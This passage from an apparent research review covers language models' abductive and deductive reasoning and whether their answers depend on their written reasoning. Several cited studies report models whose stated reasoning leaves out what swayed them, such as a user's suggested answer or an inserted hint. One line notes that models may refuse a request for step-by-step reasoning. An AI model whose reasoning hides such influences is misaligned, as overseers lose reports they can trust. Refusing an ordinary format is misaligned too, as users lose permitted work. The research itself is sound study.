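A model can also fail at abduction by applying the standard for deduction. The 216 problems in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* can reveal this error because in many of them a valid deduction is a wrong answer. In one problem, the rule is that everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy, and the observation is that some cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but this doesn't explain why they were made there, so the correct choice is "Neither is a good explanation".

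The correct answer to half the abduction problems is "neither", and GPT-4 got none of those right without worked examples. It scored 42% on abduction overall and 72% on matching deduction problems. Its abduction answers agreed with the deductive answer key more often (52%) than with the abductive one. Eight worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on abduction from 37% to 75% but lowered GPT-4's to 29%.

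Prior beliefs also affected the answers. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 47% when the rule agreed with common sense and 35% when the rule contradicted it. With examples, the gap almost disappeared for Llama 3 70B (74% and 73%). All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their answers were limited to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

The answer key counts a hypothesis as correct if it and the rule together imply the observation. White balls found anywhere would therefore count as coming from the bag of white things, regardless of how many other white balls exist or what else could explain the observation.

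RECV, the set of real claims that Tan and colleagues also used, is less artificial. In *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o whether the evidence supported or refuted each of RECV's 1,500 claims. The table gives average error rates for two matched prompt styles. In one, the model gives only a verdict, and in the other it gives a rationale before its verdict.

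| Claims | Deduction, verdict only | Deduction, rationale first | Abduction, verdict only | Abduction, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia) | 11% | 9% | 31% | 33% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate) | 11% | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| PHEMEPlus (rumours) | 20% | 20% | 43% | 46% |

Abductive claims produced at least twice as many errors in every dataset, and a written rationale made the models worse at them, especially on climate. One climate example suggests why. The claim is that recent climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, but the evidence describes only Neptune. The correct answer is "supported", because Pluto is near Neptune and probably similar. Writing out its reasoning may lead a model to answer that the claim is not supported, because the evidence never mentions Pluto. That answer would be sensible by deductive standards, but 88 of the 102 abductive climate claims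 had "supported" as the correct answer, so applying those standards would produce many wrong answers.

This is a possible explanation, but the study does not test it. The figures for the other two datasets are less certain because those datasets contain only 29 and 36 abductive claims.

### Rival hypotheses and new evidence

More recent models are also better at recognising a good explanation than at producing one. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 datasets. On a set of short stories, the average score was 84.5% when models chose between explanations and 38.2% when they wrote their own. On a set of questions about causes, the scores were 82.8% and 47.5%.

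The gap between models' scores for choosing an explanation and for writing one is partly due to the scoring method. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, whereas a judge model compares each written explanation with a single reference and may mark a good one wrong if it differs. Abduction benchmarks generally have this problem because they need an answer key, but the observations often allow several answers.

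Chain of thought helped most when the explanation had to be derived through several steps, and often hurt when the task was to suggest an open-ended hypothesis. Many of the biggest changes were in small models. Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 13% to 68% on one logic dataset, and Gemma-4-E4B fell from 40% to 3% on another. Gemini-3.8-Flash, one of the strongest models tested, fell 3 points on the first dataset and rose 4 on the second.

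Salimi and colleagues also had a judge model rate the written reasoning of three of the larger models on scales from 0 to 1. They treat this reasoning as output, not as a faithful record of the models' computation. Reasoning that led to correct answers covered more of the observations than reasoning that led to incorrect ones (0.72 against 0.61) and compared the candidates more thoroughly (0.62 against 0.52). But the order of reasoning, from evidence to hypothesis or the reverse, was almost the same in both groups (0.70 against 0.69), so the outward order of an abduction had little association with correct answers. These results are correlations, and easier questions may allow both better comparisons and more correct answers. The researchers also did not systematically check the judge's accuracy.

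A different experiment tested whether models revise a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Models received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and had to identify who was behind it. In 314 of 400 runs (78.5%), the model named the same culprit at every turn. At least 235 of those unchanged answers were wrong, since only 79 of the 400 runs ended with the correct culprit. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one. The models had their built-in reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and might revise more with it on.

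In other tasks, models chose what evidence to collect, for example by questioning a simulated patient. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant actions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured, partly because easy cases ended early and left the harder ones.

### Separate agents for each type

If models tend to mix the types of inference, one remedy is to keep them apart. Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem-of-Thought*, run the same model three times on each question, as an abductive, a deductive and an inductive agent:

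1. Each agent writes numbered steps in its assigned style.
2. A smaller model judges whether each step entails the next, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). These links score 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60.
3. Every agent's chain starts with a belief of 0.5, and each link updates the belief in the following step.
4. The system chooses the chain with the highest average belief, after a deduction for uncertainty, and takes its last step as the answer.

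If p is the belief in one step and θ is the score of the link, the belief in the next step is:

pθ / (pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ))

Under this formula, a conclusion can end up far more certain than the premise it came from. One entailment raises belief from 0.5 to 0.95, and a second raises it to 0.997. Neutral links also raise belief, because their score is above 0.5. Two raise it from 0.5 to 0.69, and ten would raise it to 0.98, even if no step were logically connected to the next.

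Entailment is also a poor test for the abductive and inductive agents. White beans on a table do not entail that they came from the bag, so a good abductive step should usually count as neutral, and so should a good inductive step. The scoring therefore favours deductive chains. The paper does not report how often each agent's chain won.

The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy on puzzles about who is telling the truth, with three to five linked statements, and on arithmetic problems of different lengths and depths. Self-consistency picks the most common of 20 answers, and CoT-Decoding finds reasoning by trying different openings to the response.

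| Method | Truth, 3 | Truth, 4 | Truth, 5 | Arithmetic, length 3 | Arithmetic, length 4 | Arithmetic, length 3, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 41% | 32% | 19% | 57% | 26% | 14% |
| Self-consistency | 48% | 47% | 38% | 21% | 6% | 17% |
| CoT-Decoding | 54% | 48% | 46% | 55% | 41% | 24% |
| Theorem-of-Thought | 70% | 56% | 43% | 59% | 45% | 21% |

Theorem-of-Thought did best in four of the six columns (the paper's caption says five). With Phi-3.5-mini, a stronger model, it scored 96% on the truth puzzles, below CoT-Decoding's 99%.

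The truth puzzles have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 19% is far below chance and suggests that many responses contained no readable answer. Some of the improvement may come from an increase in the number of readable answers. Abdaljalil and colleagues didn't run three ordinary chains through the same selection process, so it is unclear whether the different types of inference contributed anything.

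### Phases with limits on reliability

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, separate the types in time, following Peirce's later account of inquiry. Each claim carries a reliability score, and each phase sets a maximum:

| Phase | What happens | Maximum reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | The model proposes hypotheses | 0.35 |
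| Deduction | An outside check looks for conflicts with established claims | 0.75 |
| Induction | Experiments or new data test the hypothesis | 1.00 |

In their example, a model suggests that a search system would be more accurate if it could read 32,000 tokens at once instead of 4,000. The deductive check finds that this conflicts with an earlier result, which showed that accuracy stops improving beyond 16,000 tokens. The hypothesis is then narrowed to questions that combine several facts, and a test supports the narrower version.

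The design usefully records how well supported each claim is, which ARCHE's trees do not, and prevents the model from promoting its own guesses. But its limits are default settings that nobody has calibrated. Taken literally, they would also keep a proved theorem at 0.75 until someone tested it by experiment.

To combine scores, Gilda and Gilda use a weakest-link rule: a conclusion can be no more reliable than its least reliable premise. In practice they give it exactly that premise's score. If the scores are probabilities, this can be too generous. Two premises that are each 90% probable could be false on different occasions, 10% of the time each, so both are certain to be true together only 80% of the time:

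P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8

A valid conclusion from both premises is therefore only guaranteed to be at least 80% probable, but the rule gives it 90%. The gap widens with more premises. If ten independent premises are each 90% probable, the chance that all of them are true is only 35%, but the rule still gives the conclusion 90%.

The weakest-link rule is too strict when separate pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose the nurse considers a power cut as likely as not, then checks two independent signs, each of which alone would make it 90% probable. Each sign multiplies the odds by 9, so together they raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. The weakest-link rule would keep the figure at 90%. Gilda and Gilda write that a future method could let independent evidence raise confidence and still satisfy their rules, but the weakest-link rule forbids any result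 above the lowest score.

The best defence of the rule is that it comes from possibilistic logic, where scores are degrees of certainty that do not combine like probabilities, and taking the minimum is correct. But a user who sees "90% reliable" will probably read it as a probability, and the paper gives no procedure for measuring degrees of certainty.

Gilda and Gilda also propose a ceiling of 0.39 on evidence written by current models. They base it on the 25% and 39% hint-acknowledgement rates from Chen and colleagues, but those rates do not measure how often a model's statements are true. Under this ceiling, the higher limits for deduction and induction would not affect a claim that rests on such evidence.

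The paper's 100 property tests and 16 further stress tests check that the software follows its own rules on more than 100,000 generated cases. They do not measure whether a model reasons better with the protocol. Gilda and Gilda say that execution errors fell in early trials with GPT-4o on machine-learning tasks, but they give no figures and leave tests on logical reasoning for later.

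## Whether the answer depends on structured reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, favours structured reasoning because people and programs can check it more easily than free text. Being easier to check does not show whether the model used the structure to reach its answer.

When researchers edit free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what answer should follow. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the written structure, so each edit leads to one correct answer.

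### How the edits work

| Dataset | Task | Structure the model writes | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | Checklist of 6 to 8 true-or-false items | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | Check a claim against evidence | True-or-false answers to 1 to 7 questions | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | Formal query | Change a column or an operator |
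| CRUXEval | Predict the output of a short program | Line-by-line record of the variables (a trace) | Change a value |

The test has three stages:

1. The model reads the input and writes a structure and an answer.
2. The researchers edit the structure. If it was correct, they put in an error (a counterfactual edit). If it was wrong, they replace it with the correct one (a correction).
3. The model sees the input again, followed by the edited structure as though it had written that itself, and adds only the answer.

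The researchers then calculate three scores. In the formulas, m is the structure, y is the answer, C is the fixed rule, and a star marks the versions after the edit.

consistency before editing = share of cases where C(m) = y

consistency after editing = share of cases where C(m*) = y*

strong score = share of cases where both hold

The main measure is the share of cases in which the answer matched the structure before the edit but not after it. This share equals consistency before editing minus the strong score.

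Two of their grading examples use a question about the energy needed to remove electrons from silicon. The grade is the number of items marked true on an eight-item checklist. For one student, Qwen3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6, so this case passes both tests.

For another student, the model marked four checklist items true but gave a grade of 6. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, which has two true items, the model gave a 2. They write that the original checklist supported a 6, but it supported only a 4, so the grade matched the checklist only after the edit.

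For an invented third student, the model marks five items true and gives a 5, and it still gives a 5 after the researchers change one item to false. Consistency across the three students is 2/3 both before and after the edits, but the strong score is only 1/3 because just one case passes both times. The gap is 33 percentage points.

### Results for 12 models

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. They turned off Qwen's built-in thinking, so the models wrote no other reasoning. The table averages the results over all 12 models.

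| Dataset | Consistent before | Consistent after | Strong score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | 63.3% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 17.7 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 69.8% | 54.6% | 45.6% | 24.2 |
| TabFact (tables) | 29.2% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 7.3 |
| CRUXEval (code) | 46.3% | 30.3% | 22.7% | 23.6 |

Somov and colleagues found an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on every dataset except TabFact. The largest single gap was for Qwen3-235B on code, where consistency before editing was 74% and the strong score was 16%. They conclude that structures influence the answer but don't reliably determine it.

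The gap overstates the problem on grading, for the reason the three students illustrate. Qwen3 32B's grade matched its checklist in 85% of cases before editing and 86% after. If it miscounted at random in about 15% of cases, its grade would match both times in 0.85 × 0.86 = 73% of cases. Its strong score was 75%. Qwen3-235B's grade matched 83% of the time before and after editing, so random miscounting would give 69%, and its strong score was 70%. Occasional miscounting could therefore explain the whole gap for these two models.

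It cannot explain the results on code, where Qwen3-235B's consistency fell from 74% to 17% after editing. The larger Qwen models' answers usually agreed with their own traces better than the smaller models' did, but the larger models were no better at following an edited trace. A model that can work out a short program's output internally has little need for the trace. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that larger models relied less on free-form reasoning.

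The small gap on TabFact is not evidence of greater faithfulness. Models were seldom consistent to begin with, so their consistency could not fall much, and the 48% score after editing is about what random guessing between true and false would give. Some outputs were probably also unreadable, since Llama 3.2 3B scored 0% on this dataset for both accuracy and consistency.

Models also did not always need the structure. In fact-checking, the 11 models tested both ways averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist and 61% with one, so it is unsurprising that they did not rely completely on the checklist.

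### Whether a model should follow a false edit

If an edit doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have corrected an error that the edit introduced. In one of the paper's code examples, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, so a model that follows the trace would answer 14. A model that answers 8 has not followed the trace, but it has correctly predicted the program's output.

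The standard prompt includes no warning that someone may have edited the structure, so 8 is a reasonable answer. But Somov and colleagues have in mind uses such as a teacher changing an item on a grading checklist, where it would be a problem if the grade stayed the same.

If models ignored edits only because the edits were false, they should follow corrections more often than counterfactual edits. For most models and datasets, they followed corrections less often. But corrections apply only where the model got the structure wrong, and those cases may be harder. The comparison weakens the error-correction explanation without ruling it out.

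### Stronger instructions and preference training

Somov and colleagues tried two prompts that tell the model to give the structure priority over the original input. The stronger one tells it to do so "even if it contradicts common sense and your world knowledge".

On fact-checking, the stronger prompt raised the strong score from 50% to 76% for Qwen3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B. These gains suggest that both models had been treating some edits as mistakes. But the score fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen3 8B and from 10% to 1% for Qwen3-235B. The 235B model's accuracy also fell from 40% to 0%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, this probably means its answers had become unreadable. On grading, Qwen3-235B improved from 70% to 86%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 27% to 17%. The prompts made little difference on code.

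The researchers also trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. The preferred response followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original answer.

| Dataset | Qwen3 8B strong score | Qwen3 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B strong score | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 52% → 73% | 30% → 30% | 27% → 29% | 17% → 34% |
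| Fact-checking | 31% → 29% | 63% → 92% | 26% → 29% | 72% → 71% |
| Tables | 19% → 26% | 46% → 79% | 17% → 18% | 46% → 76% |
| Code | 30% → 37% | 46% → 59% | 22% → 34% | 24% → 49% |

Qwen's improvement on grading was large and stable across three training runs. Llama's 12-point gain on code is less certain because the standard deviation between runs was 14 points. On fact-checking, Qwen became much more accurate, and its verdicts matched its own checklists 93% of the time, up from 72%. Yet when a checklist was edited, the verdict followed the edit in only about three in ten of those cases (29/93). Someone who looked only at unedited outputs would think the training had made the model more faithful.

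This training also has a drawback, because a model that always follows its checklist will repeat the checklist's errors, while one that also uses the question can sometimes correct them.

### A tool that computes the answer

In another version of the test, the model passes its structure to a program, which applies the fixed rule and returns the answer. For grading, the model sends a list such as [True, False, True], and the program counts the true items. After an edit, the model only has to send the edited list instead of its original one.

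Across eight models, this reduced most of the gaps to less than 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on grading, Gemma 2 2B (26 points) and Falcon 3 3B (18 points), which may have had trouble writing the list correctly. Some of the starting gaps in this comparison differ from those in the main results, such as Qwen3 8B's gap on fact-checking, which is 63 points here and 41 there.

Somov and colleagues say the improvement generally shows that models had struggled to apply the rule themselves. For code, they say it shows that models had bypassed the trace and worked out the answer from the program. The tool would fix either problem, because it does the calculation for the model and also prevents the model from answering directly, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

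The scores before and after editing are more informative. On grading, consistency hardly changed for the largest models, which fits the explanation that they sometimes miscounted. On code, the final calculation is about as hard after an edit as before it, since doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4. Qwen3-235B therefore bypassed the trace either way. If it could do the calculation from the trace, it ignored the edited value. If it couldn't, its original answers must already have come from the program instead of the trace.

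Fact-checking allows a third explanation. The written instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but do not explain how, so the model has to infer the rule from worked examples. A model that inferred a different rule would fail the test even if it used the checklist.

The tool also lowered average accuracy on three datasets, from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on code, while accuracy on grading stayed about the same (28% and 29%). Faulty tool calls may explain some of the drop. Another likely reason is that when the models' structure was wrong, they could no longer reach a correct answer directly from the question. As with Faithful CoT, the guarantee covers only the path from the structure to the answer.

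### Subquestions in separate contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) limited what the model could see at each step instead of using a tool. One of their questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model breaks this into two subquestions, about when each band formed, and a fresh copy of the model answers each one without seeing the original question. In a final prompt, the model receives the answers, 1996 and 2004, along with the original question.

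They compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers all the subquestions in a single response. They tested one model, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one response | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
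| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts gave the best result on all three measures of faithfulness, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from chain of thought.

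When the model wrote subquestions in a single response, inserted mistakes changed three times as many answers as with chain of thought, so the answer seemed to depend more on the written reasoning. But the model was also more easily swayed by the user's suggestion, and the researchers never saw it mention that suggestion in its reasoning. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts hides the suggestion during that step, though it can still affect which subquestions the model asks and how it combines the answers.

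The inserted-mistake test may slightly favour separate contexts, because a model that sees only one subquestion has less chance to correct an earlier mistake. Another bias, making option A the correct answer to every worked example, changed accuracy by less than 3 points with every method, so it showed little difference between them.

### Two changes to the prompt

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether a prompt alone could make reasoning steps more necessary to the answer. They measured how often deleting a sentence changed DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about 100 film reviews.

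When one prompt told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, necessity rose from 14.1% to 15.4%. In the second test, a prompt to go through the review's key signs of sentiment one by one raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

The first change is too small to mean much. With the standard prompt, the share of necessary steps was 14.1% in one comparison and 11.9% in the other, and that 2.2-point difference is larger than the supposed effect. The average response also grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6, which the percentage doesn't show. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.7 necessary steps per response before and 2.7 after, so the new prompt may have had more effect than the percentages suggest.

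In the second test, accuracy fell, which makes the rise in necessity hard to interpret. The new prompt may have led to weaker arguments and less certain answers, which almost any deletion could change. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness is a property of the model and not the prompt. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which covers two prompts, one model and a task that the model could already do without written reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found much larger differences between formats, though with a different model, different tasks and a different test.

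### What carries over to typed steps

None of these studies tested steps with a declared inference type and two named premises, but some of their findings probably apply to such steps. Naming premises makes the connection between steps explicit, as subquestions do, so it may make answers more sensitive to changes in the reasoning text. But it does not hide the question, or any hint in it, from the model. Like subquestions answered in a single response, a typed argument written in a single response could therefore contain steps that affect the answer but do not disclose a hint that influenced them.

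How much the answer depends on the written reasoning is also likely to vary with the question. If the model can answer directly, as it often could in fact-checking and code, it has little need for the premises it writes. Many two-premise arguments are simple enough to answer this way, like the short puzzles that almost all of Dhoot and Hao's models solved without writing out any reasoning.

An edit to a deduction can have a single correct consequence, as in the grading task. In the clinic example, if a researcher changes the rule to "power cuts never affect the clock", the conclusion that the clock has reset no longer follows, so the model should withdraw it.

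Testing abduction takes more preparation. If the researcher deletes the premise that power cuts spoil vaccine, the power-cut hypothesis loses support, but the step doesn't determine which explanation should replace it. The researcher could instead give the model a fixed list of causes and how often each occurs. With the earlier figures, an open door (4% of nights) is a better explanation than a power cut (2%). Changing 2% to 8% makes the power cut twice as probable as the open door, so the model's answer should change to the power cut.

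For induction, the researcher could change an observation, for example by recording that the clock kept the right time through the April power cut. The model should then reject or narrow the rule that power cuts reset the clock.

Logic software is a close equivalent of the tool for deductive steps, since it can derive the conclusion from the premises. It would work for abduction or induction only if the researcher first supplied a rule for choosing the best hypothesis, such as one based on the frequencies above.

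### Thinking before the visible answer

Many current models add a complication that Somov and colleagues avoided by turning Qwen's thinking off. A required format may apply only to the visible response and not to the reasoning that comes before it:

question → earlier thinking → typed steps → answer

earlier thinking → answer (without the typed steps)

The model may already have its answer before it writes the first premise. The typed steps could then only justify that answer after the fact, and changing them might have no effect because the model's earlier thinking still contains the answer. Even if the answer did change, the steps might leave out how the model reached its original answer.

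Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes this arrangement in Claude models. Claude works through the problem "in its own words" before responding. Developers cannot turn this thinking off in several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. They can read at most a summary of it, written by a different model.

A developer can require the visible response to follow a schema, which is a list of permitted fields and their types. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the schema applies to the text of the response. Several of its rules matter for typed steps:

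- A schema cannot require a list of exactly two premises. A developer can get the same result with two separate required fields, one for each premise.
- Required fields come before optional ones. If the answer is required and the steps are optional, the model writes the answer first, so the visible steps cannot have influenced it.
- A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse. The documentation recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

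A prompt could also ask the model to use typed steps in its earlier thinking, but the model may not comply. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that reasoning models follow instructions less well in their chain of thought than in their output. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when told to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Avoiding a natural word may be harder than using a required format, so models could comply more often when asked for typed steps.

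Researchers can test how a model's earlier thinking influences its answer if they are able to edit that thinking. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a method that inserts a hint at the start of the model's thinking and leaves the question unchanged. The model continues as though it had written the hint itself. If something that normally appears in the answer is now missing, the researchers ask the model why and check whether it mentions the hint. The same method could show whether a typed argument includes the influence of the thinking that came before it.

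### An experiment on typed steps

A direct test of typed steps would compare five formats on the same questions: free-form chain of thought, numbered steps, steps with two named premises, steps with a declared type, and steps with both. The comparison would show whether any effect comes from the premises, the labels or the division into steps. For formats that don't name premises, a second model could identify the premises afterwards, as in PARC.

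The questions should include some that the model can answer without writing and some that it can't. Each would need an edit with a known consequence, such as the ones for the clinic. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning in one of the five formats, with any separate thinking turned off.
2. The researchers change a premise of the last step. They delete that step's conclusion and any stated answer, so that the model cannot copy them.
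3. In a new context, the model reads the edited reasoning and gives an answer. It does this once with all the facts from the question and once with only the question itself.
4. The researchers repeat the test after changing a premise that has no bearing on the answer, and again after replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length.

The two versions of stage 3 would distinguish between the explanations that the tool could not. If the model follows the edit when the facts are hidden but not when it can see them, it can do the calculation and is relying on the question instead of the edit. If it doesn't follow the edit in either version, the calculation is probably too hard. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the model writes its reasoning from one set of evidence and answers with another set or none. It also includes conditions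 with the last line removed and with unrelated reasoning.

The neutral text shows how much of an effect comes from disrupting the format. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses this control for models that decide whether to intervene. After allowing for format effects, it finds that the content of the reasoning has a measurable but modest influence on the decision.

Some of the edits should be corrections, because a model may have good reason to ignore a false premise. The researchers should also plant hints in some questions and check whether the cited premises mention them. They would need separate scores for validity or support, compliance, and dependence.

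Suppose the answer changes as predicted after 60 of 100 edits to relevant premises with the full typed format, and after 45 of 100 with free-form reasoning. In both formats, 10 of 100 edits to irrelevant premises produce the same change. The effect of the format is then:

(60 − 10) − (45 − 10) = 15 percentage points

With 100 edits in each group, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 points, so even this difference could be due to chance. With 400 in each group, it would be about 8 points, small enough to detect an effect of this size.

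The experiment would need models whose developers allow such edits. Recent Claude models do not accept partly prewritten responses, so open-weight models are more practical. They should include large ones, since the largest model that Somov and colleagues tested also ignored edits to its code traces most often.

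## Training models in inference types and in using their own reasoning

Unlike prompts and output formats, training changes a model's parameters. Researchers have trained models to be better at deduction, induction and abduction, and separately to make their answers depend on the reasoning they write, but success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

### Skill in each type of inference

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, wrote programs that generate puzzles for each type of inference and check the answers automatically:

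- Deduction: find truth values that make a set of logical formulas true, or report that none exist.
- Induction: fill in the missing term of a sequence that follows a hidden pattern.
- Abduction: given a network of if-then rules and some known facts, work backwards from a goal to the facts that would explain it.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on each kind of puzzle by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. A correct answer earned two points and the required layout earned one. The quality of the steps earned nothing. They then merged the three specialists by adding up their parameters with different weights:

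merged = 1.0 × deduction + 0.2 × induction + 0.1 × abduction

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

| Model | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.3% | 44.6% |
| Deduction specialist | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| Induction specialist | 37.0% | 46.9% |
| Abduction specialist | 36.5% | 46.6% |
| Merged | 37.8% | 48.1% |

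Every specialist improved on tasks quite unlike the puzzles it was trained on, but at the larger model size, the merged model did no better on average than the deduction specialist alone. Hu and colleagues did not train a specialist on another kind of checkable puzzle, so the gains may come from practice with puzzles in general rather than from the three types of inference.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, reused the puzzles after revising some of them. They had two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B, write about 142,000 solutions, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Each trained model saw either one type of inference or a mixture of all three. They compared four ways of training:

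- Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter.
- LoRA trains only compact matrices added to the existing ones.
- Up-scaling inserts new layers and trains only those.
- Upcycling gives some layers an extra block of parameters, with a router that chooses which block to use.

Upcycling was the most reliable method for Qwen, while the best method for Llama depended on the type of inference. Training on deduction transferred best to the other puzzles. Across 16 combinations of model, teacher and method, it improved induction in nine and abduction in nine. Training on abduction improved deduction in four and induction in five.

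The same order held on five more realistic benchmarks, including FOLIO, αNLI and RECV. The table shows the best average for each kind of training.

| Trained on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.7% | 70.1% |
| Induction | 57.6% | 69.5% |
| Abduction | 56.8% | 69.3% |
| All three | 56.1% | 69.0% |

The differences are small, especially for Qwen. Training on abduction did not prepare models best for abductive tasks. On a set of detective stories, Qwen scored 44.5% after training on deduction and 38.6% after training on abduction.

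These results probably do not come from learning deduction as such. Truth values can make a formula true without following from it. For example, setting A to true makes "A or B" true, but "A or B" does not imply A. The deduction puzzles therefore require trial and error as well as deduction. The revised abduction puzzles also ask for truth values that make a statement true.

The teachers' mistakes are another reason for doubt. The students with the best averages in the table imitated Llama 3.3 70B, which solved only 33% of the deduction test puzzles and 16% of the abduction ones. Cao and colleagues removed very short solutions but not wrong ones, so most of the deductive solutions that helped on realistic tasks probably had wrong answers. The students may have learned to work methodically rather than to make valid inferences.

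Neither study measured faithfulness. Cao and colleagues scored only final answers and illustrated the effect on reasoning with a few examples. In one, the premises do not establish whether Bonnie is a student. The original Llama model reversed an implication to reach a definite answer. The model correctly answered "uncertain" after training on deduction by up-scaling, but still assumed she was a student after full fine-tuning on deduction.

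Hu and colleagues had o4-mini count the deductive, inductive and abductive sentences in their models' reasoning, and found more of each after training. They told it to count sentences such as "Suppose..." as deductive, along with any in which the model checked or corrected itself, so a model could raise its deduction count without making a valid deduction.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

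Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained models on examples in which a change to the reasoning had made the original answer less likely. Their method scores each step as follows:

1. The model writes reasoning r and an answer a to a question q.
2. A program replaces step i with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, which the model rewords to match the style of the original.
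3. The model writes the rest of the reasoning again from that point, which gives the altered reasoning r⁽ⁱ⁾.
4. The score is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Suppose the model gives its original answer a probability of 90% after the original reasoning and 30% after the altered reasoning. The score is ln 0.90 − ln 0.30 ≈ 1.10, which means the answer has become about a third as probable, since e^1.10 is about 3. If the probability stays at 90%, the score is zero.

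Swaroop and colleagues kept altered reasoning only if it scored between 0.5 and 8, because lower scores usually meant that the model had ignored the change and higher scores usually meant that the text had become incoherent. They trained the model only on what came after the irrelevant fact, so that it would not learn to write such facts. The table compares the results with those of the same models trained on answers alone. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions that require combining facts.

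| Model | GSM8K: score | GSM8K: accuracy | StrategyQA: score | StrategyQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

The scores rose in every case. For Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA, a typical change to a step had made the answer only 1.03 times less probable, but after training the figure was 1.8 times. Part of the difference may come from the comparison models, since training on answers without reasoning could weaken the link between reasoning and answers. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's 9-point fall on GSM8K is too large for the stated margins of error to explain.

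To protect accuracy, the researchers added the correct answer to the end of the higher-scoring examples, which works against the method's aim. When the model's original answer was correct, this teaches it to return to that answer despite the disrupted reasoning. Removing all training on answers raised Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K from 1.33 to 3.14, but lowered its accuracy from 87% to 39%.

*CASE* combines training with a restriction on what the model can read. The training has four kinds of example:

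- ordinary questions with reasoning and answers;
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model must then give;
- questions with a line saying that a professor believes a wrong answer, followed by the original reasoning and answer;
- the reasoning and answer with the question removed.

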